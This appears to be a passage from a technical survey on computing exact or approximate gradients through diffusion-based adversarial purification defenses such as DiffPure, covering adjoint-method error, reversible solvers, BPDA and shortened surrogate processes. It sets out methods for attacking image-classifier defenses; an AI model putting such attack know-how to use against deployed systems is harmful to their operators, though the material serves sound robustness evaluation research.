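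Nie and colleagues call the result a full gradient. The name fits in that the calculation covers the whole denoising process, unlike BPDA or a surrogate process. They also say that the gradient closely matches the true value if the solver's numerical error is small. Similarly, the convergence theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees the right gradient only as the step size goes to zero. Du and colleagues therefore class DiffPure's adjoint gradients as approximate.

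### One Euler step, forward and back

A single step with one number shows where the error comes from. Take the equation $dx/dt = -x^3$, start at $x = 1$, and advance by 0.1 with Euler's method, which follows the slope at the start of the step:

$$x_1 = 1 - 0.1 \times 1^3 = 0.9, \qquad \frac{dx_1}{dx_0} = 1 - 0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.7 .$$

The adjoint solver begins at 0.9 and has no record of the original 1. Its own Euler step back uses the Jacobian and the slope at 0.9:

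$$a_0 = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.757, \qquad \tilde x_0 = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.9729 .$$

The gradient is 8% too large, and the reconstructed starting point is off by 0.027. If the defense had taken another step before this one, the adjoint solver would evaluate that step's Jacobian at 0.9729 instead of 1. The reconstruction error from each backward step carries over into the next.

The exact solution of this equation reaches 0.913 at time 0.1, and its derivative with respect to the starting value is $1.2^{-3/2}$, or about 0.761. The adjoint's 0.757 is a reasonable approximation of that derivative. But a defense that takes this Euler step outputs 0.9, and the derivative of that output is 0.7.

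Smaller steps shrink the gap between the two derivatives. With two steps of 0.05, the derivative of the steps is 0.735 and the adjoint gives 0.759, so the gap falls from 0.057 to 0.024.

Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) derive the same mismatch for neural networks in *ANODE*. They point out that, for a single Euler step, the adjoint method amounts to backpropagating through the network with its output in place of its input. They find that the error is generally proportional to the step size. They also write that the error can become large for small steps, which looks like a mistake, since an error proportional to the step size shrinks as the step size does.

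An 8% error in one number would not affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But the error can flip a sign when a pixel affects the loss by several routes whose contributions nearly cancel. Suppose one route contributes the 0.7 above and another contributes −0.73, which the adjoint method computes correctly. The true total is −0.03, but the adjoint total is 0.027, so PGD changes the pixel in the wrong direction.

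### Why running backward can amplify the error

If the forward process pulls nearby states together, the backward process pushes them apart and amplifies any error in the reconstructed state. Gholami and colleagues illustrate this with $dx/dt = -100x$, run for one unit of time from $x = 1$, which shrinks the state to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. They report that solving forward and then backward to within 1% takes about 200,000 steps. With a rate of −10,000, the final state is too small for double precision to represent, so the starting state cannot be recovered from it.

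Their other examples are closer to neural networks. For a 100-dimensional equation with random weights and a ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero), a round trip in single precision needed 10,000 steps. The round trip became feasible when the weights were rescaled to stretch the state less. They also sent an image through a single convolution layer with random weights, treated as a differential equation, and then ran the equation backward. The result was completely different from the original, even when the solver used adaptive step sizes.

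Purification is meant to bring a clean image and its attacked copy to nearly the same state. Neural ODEs with stable equilibrium points, such as the SODEF defense, also pull nearby states together by design. The better such a defense works, the harder it is to reconstruct its earlier states from its output.

The choice of solver matters too. For the linear equation $dx/dt = \lambda x$, an Euler step forward and another back multiply the state by

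$$(1 + \lambda h)(1 - \lambda h) = 1 - (\lambda h)^2 .$$

With a second-order Runge–Kutta solver, which evaluates the slope twice per step, the factor per round trip is $1 + (\lambda h)^4/4$. At $\lambda h = 0.1$, the round-trip error is 1% for Euler's method and 0.0025% for Runge–Kutta.

Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, analyze the round trip for general equations. They conclude that the leading error cannot cancel for odd-order solvers, such as Euler's method, and cancels for even-order solvers only if the network leaves its input unchanged. The even-order conclusion seems too pessimistic, as the Runge–Kutta example shows. Their formula adds the forward error at the end time directly to the backward error at the start time, without first carrying the forward error back to the start time. The odd-order conclusion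 is the relevant one here because DiffPure uses Euler–Maruyama, the version of Euler's method for noisy equations.

*AdjointDEIS* (2024) objects that Euler–Maruyama approximates the linear part of DiffPure's drift, $-\tfrac12\beta(t)x$, even though that part has an exact solution. It also criticizes the backward Euler-type solve for low accuracy and poor stability, and proposes solvers that handle the linear part exactly. These solvers reduce the error, but they still differentiate an equation instead of the steps that the defense ran.

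### Discretizing before or after differentiating

Numerical analysts distinguish gradient methods by whether they discretize or differentiate first. Backpropagation and checkpointing use discretize-then-differentiate, which fixes the steps that the computer will take and then applies the chain rule to them. The adjoint method uses differentiate-then-discretize, which derives a continuous equation for the gradient and then chooses steps for solving it. Much of the literature calls these approaches "discretize-then-optimize" and "optimize-then-discretize".

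Leburu, Nurbekyan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations*, work out the discretize-first version for Euler–Maruyama. With steps of size $\Delta t$ and noise that does not depend on the state, it comes to

$$p_n = \left(I + \Delta t\,\frac{\partial f(t_n, X_n)}{\partial X_n}\right)^{\!\top} p_{n+1},$$

where $p_n$ is the gradient with respect to the state $X_n$. They call this a discrete adjoint, so the word "adjoint" alone does not mean that a gradient is approximate. What matters is that the Jacobian uses $X_n$, the state from which the forward step actually started. In the example above, evaluating the adjoint step at 1 instead of 0.9 would have given exactly 0.7.

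*Mixed Precision Training of Neural ODEs* (2025) notes that a discretize-first gradient remains accurate even when the solver is crude, because it differentiates what the solver computed. According to *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025), discretizing first and differentiating first give the same gradient in the limit of infinitely small steps, provided that the network's activation function is smooth enough. ReLU does not meet this condition because it has a corner at zero.

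Which order is better depends on what the gradient is for. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues regard the differential equation as the model, so in their view backpropagating through the solver introduces extra numerical error. A scientist fitting a physical law might reasonably agree. That view doesn't suit an attacker, because the classifier labels the image that the program produced, including its discretization errors.

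The adjoint method also saves very little memory here, because DiffPure's stored states are tiny compared with the graph of a single step, which both methods need. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends discretizing first and checkpointing in most practical settings. Other methods keep the backward solve but avoid the error. *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021) uses an integrator that yields the exact gradient at the forward step size, and algebraically reversible solvers recover the earlier states by undoing each step.

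### Evidence from training neural ODEs

Most measurements of adjoint error come from training, where the gradient is taken with respect to the network's weights. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues found that using the adjoint method did not hurt accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their adjoint-trained network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.47% for a similar network trained by backpropagating through a Runge–Kutta solver.

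Gholami and colleagues consider MNIST too easy to reveal the problem. They replaced blocks of two standard image classifiers with differential equations, then trained both on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With Euler's method, the adjoint gradient led to lower test accuracy than the exact gradient in every case. With an adaptive fourth- and fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver, adjoint training diverged in the first epoch. Their own method, ANODE, uses checkpointing with one segment per block. It stores the input to each block, and during the backward pass it reruns one block at a time, saves the intermediate values and differentiates the steps.

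ANODE uses a fixed number of steps. Zhuang and colleagues wanted to keep adaptive solvers, which try a step, estimate its error, and retry with a smaller step if the error is too large. Their adaptive checkpoint adjoint (ACA) is a form of checkpointing that stores the state and time of every accepted step, so the backward pass can rerun each step at the same size. It discards the computation graphs of rejected attempts.

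ACA treats each step size as a constant. In an adaptive solver the step size depends on the input, so ACA leaves out a small part of the derivative. That part should be minor when the error tolerance is tight, because changing the step size then barely changes the result. For a defense with fixed steps, such as DiffPure, ACA leaves nothing out.

Zhuang and colleagues compared ACA with the adjoint method and with direct backpropagation through the solver, including its search for step sizes. The image classifiers all had the same architecture. In the three-body task, a network given partial information about the physics had to predict two years of motion for three mutually attracting planets after training on the first year.

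| Gradient method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Hours for 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 | Three-body mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 9.8% | 30.6% | about 18 | 3.47 |
| Direct backpropagation | 9.3% | 29.4% | more than 30 | 0.21 |
| ACA | 4.85% | 22.66% | about 9 | 0.16 |

ACA halved the adjoint method's classification error on CIFAR-10 in half the training time. More accurate gradients can't be the whole explanation, because direct backpropagation doesn't reconstruct states either, and it did barely better than the adjoint method. Zhuang and colleagues attribute direct backpropagation's result to the very deep graph that the step-size search creates, which can make gradients vanish or explode. The training setups also differed. ACA used a lower-order solver, and direct backpropagation used batches of 32 images instead of 128 because of its memory use.

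In the cleaner three-body result, both methods that keep the forward trajectory had errors more than 15 times smaller than the adjoint method's. The system is chaotic, so small errors in the state grow quickly. But when the model already contained the law of gravity and only the three masses were unknown, the adjoint method and direct backpropagation both had an error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0007 for ACA. The harm from adjoint error therefore varies a lot with the equation.

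We also can't infer directly from training results how an inaccurate gradient would affect an attack. Training averages over many images and may tolerate the inaccuracy, or the errors may accumulate over thousands of updates. An attack follows the gradient for one image at a time, with the network's weights fixed.

### How DiffPure's gradient was checked

Nie and colleagues did test their adjoint gradient, on a case with a known answer. They assumed that the data were single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_0 = 0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and tried five variances from 0.01 to 1. Noising a Gaussian produces another Gaussian, with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, so a formula can replace the denoising network. The derivative of the denoised value with respect to the noisy one also has a formula:

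$$\frac{\partial x(0)}{\partial x(t^*)} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}}{1 - \alpha + \sigma_0^2\,\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the original variance that survives the noising. They compared the adjoint gradient with this value at several step sizes. The relative error fell steadily as the steps shrank, at the same rate for every variance, and they concluded that the adjoint gradient closely matches the truth when the steps are small.

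Their formulas imply that this test could not detect reconstruction error. For Gaussian data the drift is

$$f_{\text{rev}}(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\frac{(\sigma_t^2 - 2)\,x + 2\mu_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

which is linear in $x$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x} = \beta(t)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} - \frac12\right),$$

and $x$ has dropped out. The backward equation for the gradient therefore never uses the reconstructed state. The solver could reconstruct every state wrongly and still return the same gradient.

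The reconstruction could have been poor. With a common noise schedule, in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, and with $t^* = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.01$, denoising shrinks the difference between two inputs to about 8% of its original size. Running backward therefore magnifies an error in the final state about twelvefold, and the test would not detect the magnified error.

The check was also easy because the forward Euler steps and the backward ones multiply the gradient by the same factors, except for one at each end of the run, so the adjoint gradient nearly equals the exact gradient of the steps. A single input value also leaves only one sign to get right. The test could still catch gross mistakes. If the software had also omitted the minus sign missing from the printed proposition, the gradient would have grown where it should have shrunk, and smaller steps would not have removed the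 error.

A mixture of two Gaussians would have been a more demanding test, because its drift is nonlinear but still has a formula. A hundred steps on a single number fit easily in memory, so ordinary backpropagation could have computed the exact gradient for comparison. *Differentiate the Solver, Not the Equation* (2026), a paper on physical simulation, uses automatic differentiation through the executed program as its reference for this reason.

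The other test used the real defense. Nie and colleagues cut the step size from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ and found that robust accuracy barely changed, so they kept the larger steps to save time. This is some evidence in their favor, because a tenfold cut should have strengthened the attack if discretization error had been weakening it. But robust accuracy is a rough measure of gradient quality. An attack whose gradient is poor at both step sizes would produce the same result, and the examples from Gholami and colleagues show that a contracting process can need far more than ten times as many steps before it can be reversed. The smaller step size also changed the defense itself by making it take ten times as many steps.

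Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later found much lower robust accuracy for DiffPure by backpropagating directly through a shortened version of the defense. *ADBM* (2024) cites their work in calling the adjoint evaluation flawed. The shortened process does not give the exact gradient either, so their result shows that the adjoint attack was weak, but not how much of that weakness came from reconstruction error.

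## Reversible solvers and reversible layers

The adjoint method gives inaccurate gradients because it only approximately reconstructs the defense's earlier states. If a program can undo every step exactly, it can recover each state from the next one and get the same gradient as checkpointing without storing earlier states. Researchers have built reversible network layers and equation solvers, but these are of limited use to an attacker because the defender chooses the steps, and few defenders have chosen reversible ones.

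### Additive coupling

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built image classifiers from layers that a program can run backward. Each block splits its input into two groups of channels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

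$F$ and $G$ don't need to be invertible. For example, neither $F(u) = u^2$ nor $G(u) = \max(0, u-3)$ has an inverse. With inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the block outputs $y_1 = 1 + F(2) = 5$ and $y_2 = 2 + G(5) = 4$. Subtraction then recovers the inputs, $x_2 = 4 - G(5) = 2$ and $x_1 = 5 - F(2) = 1$.

The gradient follows the same route. Writing a bar for the derivative of the loss with respect to a variable, the backward pass computes

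$$\bar x_1 = \bar y_1 + G'(y_1)\,\bar y_2, \qquad \bar x_2 = \bar y_2 + F'(x_2)\,\bar x_1.$$

If the loss is $y_2$, this gives $\bar x_1 = 1$ and $\bar x_2 = 1 + 4 = 5$, which matches the result of differentiating $y_2 = x_2 + x_1 + x_2^2 - 3$ directly.

Memory holds the activations of only one block at a time, however deep the network is. The program also has to store the inputs to the few layers that reduce the image's resolution, because those layers discard information. Gomez and colleagues put the extra computation at about 33% by operation count, the same as for checkpointing, and closer to 50% on graphics cards. Reversibility barely reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, their 104-layer network had an error of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary 101-layer network.

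In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number and then subtracting it does not always recover the original value exactly, and these small errors accumulate from block to block. Gomez and colleagues measured the angle between gradients computed from stored activations and those computed from reconstructed ones. The angle grew during training but remained small, and the network trained equally well with either gradient.

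### Solvers that carry a second variable

The Euler step $x + h f(x)$ has no inverse formula of this kind. *Explicit and Effectively Symmetric Schemes for Neural SDEs on Lie Groups* (Shmelev, Thompson and Salvi, 2025) points out that a Runge–Kutta method is reversible only if it is implicit, meaning that each step requires solving an equation. Most reversible solvers avoid solving an equation at each step by keeping a second variable alongside the state.

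The asynchronous leapfrog method carries an estimate $v$ of the slope. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2021), in *MALI*, adopted it for neural ODEs a year after their checkpointing method, ACA. One step of size $h$ from $(z, v)$ to $(z', v')$ is

$$k = z + \tfrac h2 v, \qquad v' = 2f(k) - v, \qquad z' = k + \tfrac h2 v',$$

where $v$ starts out as $f(z)$. To go back, the solver computes $k = z' - \frac h2 v'$, which is the same midpoint as before, so $f(k)$ is also the same. Then $v = 2f(k) - v'$ and $z = k - \frac h2 v$.

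For the equation $dx/dt = -x^3$ used earlier, starting at 1 with $h = 0.1$, the slope is $-1$ and the midpoint is 0.95. The step gives $v' = -0.71475$ and $z' = 0.91426$. Reversing the step recovers 0.95 and then exactly 1, whereas the adjoint method's Euler step returned 0.9729.

The error in the leapfrog solution is proportional to $h^2$, compared with $h$ for Euler's method. The backward pass needs only the final $z$ and $v$, plus the graph of one evaluation of $f$. That let Zhuang and colleagues train a neural ODE on ImageNet with four GPUs, where ACA and ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory. The model reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 63% for the adjoint method.

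Noisy equations need a different scheme. Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, introduced the reversible Heun method, which keeps a second copy $w$ of the state. Let $D_n(w) = \mu(w)\,\Delta t + \sigma(w)\,\Delta W_n$ be the change over one step that the drift $\mu$, the noise strength $\sigma$ and the random increment $\Delta W_n$ produce at $w$. The forward step is

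$$w_{n+1} = 2z_n + D_n(w_n) - w_n, \qquad z_{n+1} = z_n + \tfrac12\big[D_n(w_n) + D_n(w_{n+1})\big].$$

The reverse step has the same form as the forward step, but it flips the signs of $\Delta t$ and $\Delta W_n$ and regenerates the forward noise from a seed. The typical error of a simulated path shrinks in proportion to the square root of the step size, or to the step size itself if the noise strength is constant.

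Kidger and colleagues compared gradients from the backward solve with exact ones on a random equation with 32 variables. With the ordinary midpoint method, the relative error was 9% for a single step and about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for 1,024 steps. With reversible Heun, the error stayed between $10^{-17}$ and $10^{-14}$, in the range of rounding error. It rose slightly with the number of steps because each step adds rounding.

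McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, showed how to make any one-step solver reversible. If the original solver moves the state by $\Psi_h$, the new one computes

$$y_{n+1} = \lambda y_n + (1-\lambda) z_n + \Psi_h(z_n), \qquad z_{n+1} = z_n - \Psi_{-h}(y_{n+1}),$$

with a coupling parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The inverse is

$$z_n = z_{n+1} + \Psi_{-h}(y_{n+1}), \qquad y_n = \lambda^{-1}\big[y_{n+1} - (1-\lambda)z_n - \Psi_h(z_n)\big].$$

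Their printed backpropagation algorithm has $\Psi_h$ in the first of these two lines, which would not undo the step. The new solver has the same order of accuracy as the original and stores two states, but it calls the network twice as often.

McCallum and Foster report that training with reversible Euler on a 1,000-step astrophysics problem took 1.5 minutes, compared with 5.2 minutes for checkpointing with 44 saved states. Reversible Euler was faster even though it needs more evaluations per step, four forward and two backward. Checkpointing needs at most three forward and one backward, because by the binomial formula 44 saved states are enough to cover 1,000 steps with at most two reruns of each. The network was tiny, so the checkpointing software's overhead probably accounts for the difference. The number of evaluations would matter more with a large denoising network, and storing every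 state takes only two forward evaluations and one backward per step.

### Stability

Numerical analysts test a solver's stability on the equation $dx/dt = \alpha x$ with $\alpha$ negative. The true solution decays to zero, and a stable solver's output does too. The leapfrog method fails this test at every step size. Each step multiplies one combination of $z$ and $v$ by $h\alpha + \sqrt{h^2\alpha^2 + 1}$ and another by $h\alpha - \sqrt{h^2\alpha^2+1}$. At $h\alpha = -0.1$ these factors are 0.905 and −1.105, so an error of alternating sign grows by about 10% per step while the true solution shrinks by about 10%.

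The two factors always multiply to −1. Reversible Heun has the same two factors and so the same instability. The pair of variables as a whole neither shrinks nor grows, so anything that shrinks in one direction has to grow in another. This is a problem for purification, which is supposed to shrink the attacker's change, because a reversible solver has to keep the information about that change in its second variable.

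Zhuang and colleagues answer that stability concerns infinitely long runs, and that the leapfrog method performs well over bounded ones. This is reasonable when contraction is mild, because the error grows over a whole run by about as much as the solution shrinks. If a process shrinks differences to 8% of their size, the error grows about twelvefold, which may be tolerable, but if it shrinks them to three parts in ten million, the error grows by a factor of several million. Smaller steps reduce the initial error but barely change this growth factor.

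Zhuang and colleagues also offer a damped version, $v' = v + 2\eta(f(k) - v)$ with $\eta$ below 1, which is stable for some step sizes. The damping lowers the accuracy to that of Euler's method. The inverse divides by $1 - 2\eta$, so it is undefined at $\eta = 1/2$.

In McCallum and Foster's method, the two factors multiply to $\lambda$, which leaves some room for decay. With Euler's method as the base, the solver is stable if $h|\alpha| < 1 - \lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ widens this range but also increases the factor $\lambda^{-1}$, which amplifies rounding error in the backward pass. McCallum and Foster recommend values from 0.99 to 0.999. At 0.99, the stable range ends at $h|\alpha| = 0.01$, compared with 2 for plain Euler.

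Shmelev and colleagues give up exact reversibility. They extend a family of explicit Runge–Kutta methods called EES to noisy equations. These methods carry no second variable, and running a step back with negative $h$ recovers the starting state very closely but not perfectly. On the test equation, their three-stage method multiplies the state by

$$R(\rho) = 1 + \rho + \tfrac12\rho^2 + \tfrac18\rho^3, \qquad \rho = h\alpha,$$

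so a step forward and another back multiply it by $R(\rho)R(-\rho) = 1 - \rho^6/64$. At $\rho = -0.1$ the round-trip error is $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, smaller than single-precision rounding. Euler's method has an error of $10^{-2}$ under the same conditions.

| Solver | Network evaluations per forward step | Exactly reversible? | Stable range of $h\lvert\alpha\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | no | below 2 |
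| Asynchronous leapfrog | 1 | yes | none |
| Reversible Heun | 1 | yes | none |
| McCallum–Foster Euler, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 2 | yes | below 0.01 |
| Three-stage EES | 3 | nearly | below about 3.1 |

The difference in stability sometimes matters. Shmelev and colleagues trained models on a strongly fluctuating random process, giving each solver the same number of network evaluations. The final error was 0.05 with the EES method and between 1.02 and 1.30 with reversible Heun and two McCallum–Foster solvers. On a model of rough market volatility, all four had the same error.

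Some classifiers repeat a layer until its output stops changing, so they need a fixed-point solver instead. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes a reversible fixed-point solver that allows exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of iterations.

### Coupled diffusion samplers

Researchers also want reversible samplers for editing images with diffusion models. To edit a photograph, they run the sampler backward to find the noise that would have produced it, change the text prompt, and run the sampler forward again. Any error in the backward run causes unwanted changes to the picture.

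Wallace and colleagues made the process exactly invertible in *EDICT* (2022) by applying coupling to DDIM, a common sampler that draws no noise after its starting point. DDIM's step has the form $a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon(x_t, t)$, where $\epsilon$ is the denoising network. EDICT runs two copies of the image, $x$ and $y$, and updates each one using the network's output on the other:

$$x' = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon(y_t, t), \qquad y' = a_t y_t + b_t\,\epsilon(x', t).$$

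It then mixes the copies:

$$x_{t-1} = p\,x' + (1-p)\,y', \qquad y_{t-1} = p\,y' + (1-p)\,x_{t-1}.$$

Solving these four equations in reverse order recovers $x_t$ and $y_t$. Without the mixing, the copies drift apart and the images become distorted.

The mixing shrinks the gap between the copies by a factor of $p^2$ at each step, so the inverse has to stretch it by $1/p^2$, which magnifies rounding errors. With $p = 0.93$, this stretching alone would magnify a rounding error in the gap about 1,400 times over 50 reverse steps. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) notes that EDICT also needs twice as many network evaluations as DDIM.

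*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) presents the group's next method, DOODL, which differentiates through a complete EDICT run. DOODL adjusts the starting noise by following the gradient of a classifier applied to the finished image. Because EDICT is invertible, DOODL can compute this gradient in constant memory. An attack on a purification defense needs the same type of gradient, with the classifier's error as the loss.

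DOODL's sampler is designed to be invertible, but *DITTO* (2024), a paper on music generation, reports that DOODL's official code uses ordinary checkpointing, storing the inputs to each step. Undoing the steps instead would take two more network passes per step.

*Rex* (Blasingame and Liu, 2025) applies McCallum and Foster's construction to diffusion models, with or without noise during sampling. It first changes variables so that the solver handles the linear part of the equation exactly. On 100 photographs, the solver's round-trip error was the lowest at 10, 20 and 50 steps, usually by a factor of ten or more. Among competing methods, O-BELM's error grew with the number of steps, and BDIA failed badly at image editing. Blasingame and Liu attribute both problems to instability.

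### The attacker cannot choose the solver

Blasingame and Liu's simplest solver, which they call the reversible version of DDIM, is a different sampler from DDIM, with two coupled states and different outputs. McCallum and Foster's reversible Euler method differs from Euler in the same way. For $dx/dt = -x^3$ from $x = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, both methods give 0.9 after one step. After the second step, Euler gives 0.8271 and the reversible version, with $\lambda = 0.99$, gives 0.8206.

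An attacker who replaced DiffPure's solver with a reversible one would therefore get the exact gradient of a different function. In the one-step example, the defense's Euler step has a derivative of 0.7, while the leapfrog step has a derivative of 0.770. The leapfrog derivative is exact for the leapfrog step, but the adjoint method's 0.757 is closer to the correct value of 0.7.

A reversible solver gives an attacker the right gradient only if the defense runs that solver. DiffPure instead uses Euler–Maruyama, and Langevin purification has its own fixed update. Attackers can follow the simpler advice in *Greed is Good* (2025), a paper on guiding generative models, and differentiate the solver's own steps whenever memory allows.

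### Undoing the defense's own steps

The attacker can also try to invert the steps that the defense really took. Given the output $y = x + h f(x)$ of an Euler step, the unknown $x$ satisfies $x = y - h f(x)$, which suggests the iteration

$$x^{(j+1)} = y - h f\big(x^{(j)}\big).$$

If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it stretches the distance between any two points by at most a factor of $L$, then each iteration multiplies the error by at most $hL$, so the iteration converges whenever $hL < 1$. For a noisy step, the attacker first subtracts the replayed noise. Patrick Kidger's thesis, *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), distinguishes this analytic reversibility from algebraic reversibility, where the inverse has a closed formula.

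In the running example, the attacker knows the output 0.9 and starts the iteration there. The successive estimates are 0.9729, 0.9921, 0.9976 and 0.9993, approaching the true value of 1. The adjoint method's backward Euler step returned the first of these, so the adjoint method in effect stops after one iteration. Getting within $10^{-7}$ of the true value takes about 12 iterations, each requiring an evaluation of $f$, while reading the state from memory requires no evaluations.

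The condition $hL < 1$ can fail for a purifier. Under the Gaussian formulas given earlier, with the same noise schedule and steps of 0.001, $h$ times the derivative never exceeds about 0.03 for data with variance 0.01. But it reaches about 1.1 on the final denoising step in a direction where clean images don't vary. That step removes nearly all the remaining noise in that direction and most of the information about the previous state. A trained network is probably less extreme, but reversal is still likely to be hardest at the end of the run, where the backward pass begins.

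Rounding also limits reversibility, because reversing a contracting process amplifies errors, as it does in the adjoint method. If every step shrinks some direction by 1%, going back through 100 steps magnifies an error in that direction 2.7 times, which does little harm. Going back through 1,500 steps magnifies it about 3.5 million times. A single-precision rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ would then become 0.2, a fifth of the range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. More iterations would not help, because the final state no longer contains the digits needed to recover the first state.

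*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) solved this problem for gradient descent with momentum by saving the lost digits. The method differentiates through an entire training run by reversing it. Momentum training multiplies a running velocity by a constant such as 0.9 at every step, which loses about $\log_2(1/0.9) = 0.15$ bits per number. Storing only these bits takes about 200 times less memory than saving a full 32-bit number at every step, which matches the reduction the paper reports.

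The same trick would be hard to apply to a purifier, because a denoising step shrinks combinations of pixels by amounts that depend on the image. In momentum training, every number shrinks by the same known factor, so the program can work out which digits it is about to lose.

Even a network with an exact inverse formula can lose too much precision. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) found that common invertible architectures can become impossible to invert numerically, which makes memory-saving backpropagation produce incorrect gradients. For memory-saving backpropagation, they propose a training penalty that keeps the inverse stable, but someone attacking an already trained network can't apply it. The small angles that Gomez and colleagues measured therefore don't guarantee accurate gradients for every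 reversible network. An attacker can check a particular network by storing its activations for a few images and comparing the gradients computed from them with those computed by inverting the network.

### The saving compared with stored images

In the notation of Zhuang and colleagues, checkpointing every state takes memory proportional to $N_f + N_t$, and a reversible solver takes memory proportional to $N_f + 1$, where $N_f$ is the size of one step's graph measured in states and $N_t$ is the number of steps. For a CIFAR-10 denoiser with a graph of about 100 MB per step, $N_f$ is around 8,000, so with DiffPure's 100 steps, reversibility would save just over 1% of the memory. It saves almost no GPU memory if the saved states are stored off the GPU, which is also possible.

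Reversibility saves much more memory when the state is large and the step is small, as in the earlier example of a feedback classifier with 205 GB of states. If its designers had built it from reversible steps, an attacker could recover those states without storing them.

### Attacks on reversible defenses

Published attacks on defenses that use reversible computation seem to be very rare. The clearest example is a small test in the MALI paper, where Zhuang and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier, a neural ODE trained for accuracy, without any purification. They used FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 70% to 14.7%, while an ordinary residual network's fell to 13.0%. At 2/255, the accuracies were 10.4% and 9.6%, respectively.

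Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the neural ODE is more robust, but the evidence is thin because the advantage is under two points and FGSM is a weak attack. They did not report results for PGD, which would probably have lowered both accuracies considerably.

They also varied the solver, computing the gradient with one of four solvers and classifying the attacked image with the same or a different one. When the classifier ran on Dopri5, an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver, gradients from Dopri5 left 15.15% accuracy at 1/255, and gradients from the other solvers left about 15.7%. When it ran on the leapfrog solver, leapfrog gradients left 14.69% and the others 14.77% to 14.82%. Using the same solver for both steps made no clear difference for the remaining two.

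A mismatched solver therefore weakened the attack by at most about half a point. But this network gives nearly the same output under all four solvers, and a one-step attack uses the gradient only once. The result suggests that a substitute solver can be good enough when it closely reproduces the defense's output. It provides little evidence about purifiers that take hundreds of noisy steps, or about attacks that use the gradient a hundred times.

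## Skipping the defense or shortening it in the backward pass

Checkpointing, the adjoint method and reversible solvers are all meant to differentiate through the whole defense. BPDA and surrogate processes are approximations that need less computation. BPDA in its usual form leaves the defense out of the backward pass, while a surrogate process replaces it with a shorter version.

### Treating the defense as the identity

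Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for defenses with no usable derivative, so the function that replaces the defense in the backward pass has to be differentiable and close to the original. One of their targets, thermometer encoding, turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their attack replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

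A purifier returns an image that looks much like its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker purifies the image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image, and applies that gradient unchanged to the original. In the notation used earlier,

$$\text{exact: } g_0 = g_K\, J_{K-1} \cdots J_0, \qquad \text{identity: } \hat g_0 = g_K .$$

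The purifier needs no computation graph, so memory only has to hold the classifier's. For a randomized defense, Hill and colleagues purify the image $H$ times and average the gradients at the purified copies $\hat x_h$:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_{\hat x_h} L\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} f(\hat x_j),\, y\Big).$$

Dropping the Jacobians does little harm if their product is close to the identity matrix. Being close to a positive multiple of the identity is also enough, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Having each $J_k$ near the identity helps, but the deviations compound. If each differs from the identity by at most $\varepsilon$ in matrix norm, the product can differ by up to $(1+\varepsilon)^K - 1$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 10% after 10 steps and 170% after 100.

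An effective purifier can't satisfy this condition in every direction. If the product were the identity matrix, any small change to the input would reach the classifier intact. Under the Gaussian formulas given earlier, with the same noise schedule, denoising from time 0.1 keeps about 95% of a small change in a direction where clean images have variance 1, but only about 8% where the variance is 0.01. BPDA gives both directions full weight, so the attacker uses part of the perturbation on patterns that the purifier mostly removes.

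### Running a coarser version

Lee and Kim kept the purifier in the gradient by using a version with fewer denoising steps. Each step of a diffusion model estimates the clean image from the current noisy one, then mixes noise back in to match a lower noise level. That level can be much lower, so a sampler can go from level 100 to level 0 in a hundred steps of one level or ten steps of ten, removing the same total noise. The attacker backpropagates through the whole shorter version, then tests the finished adversarial image on the full defense.

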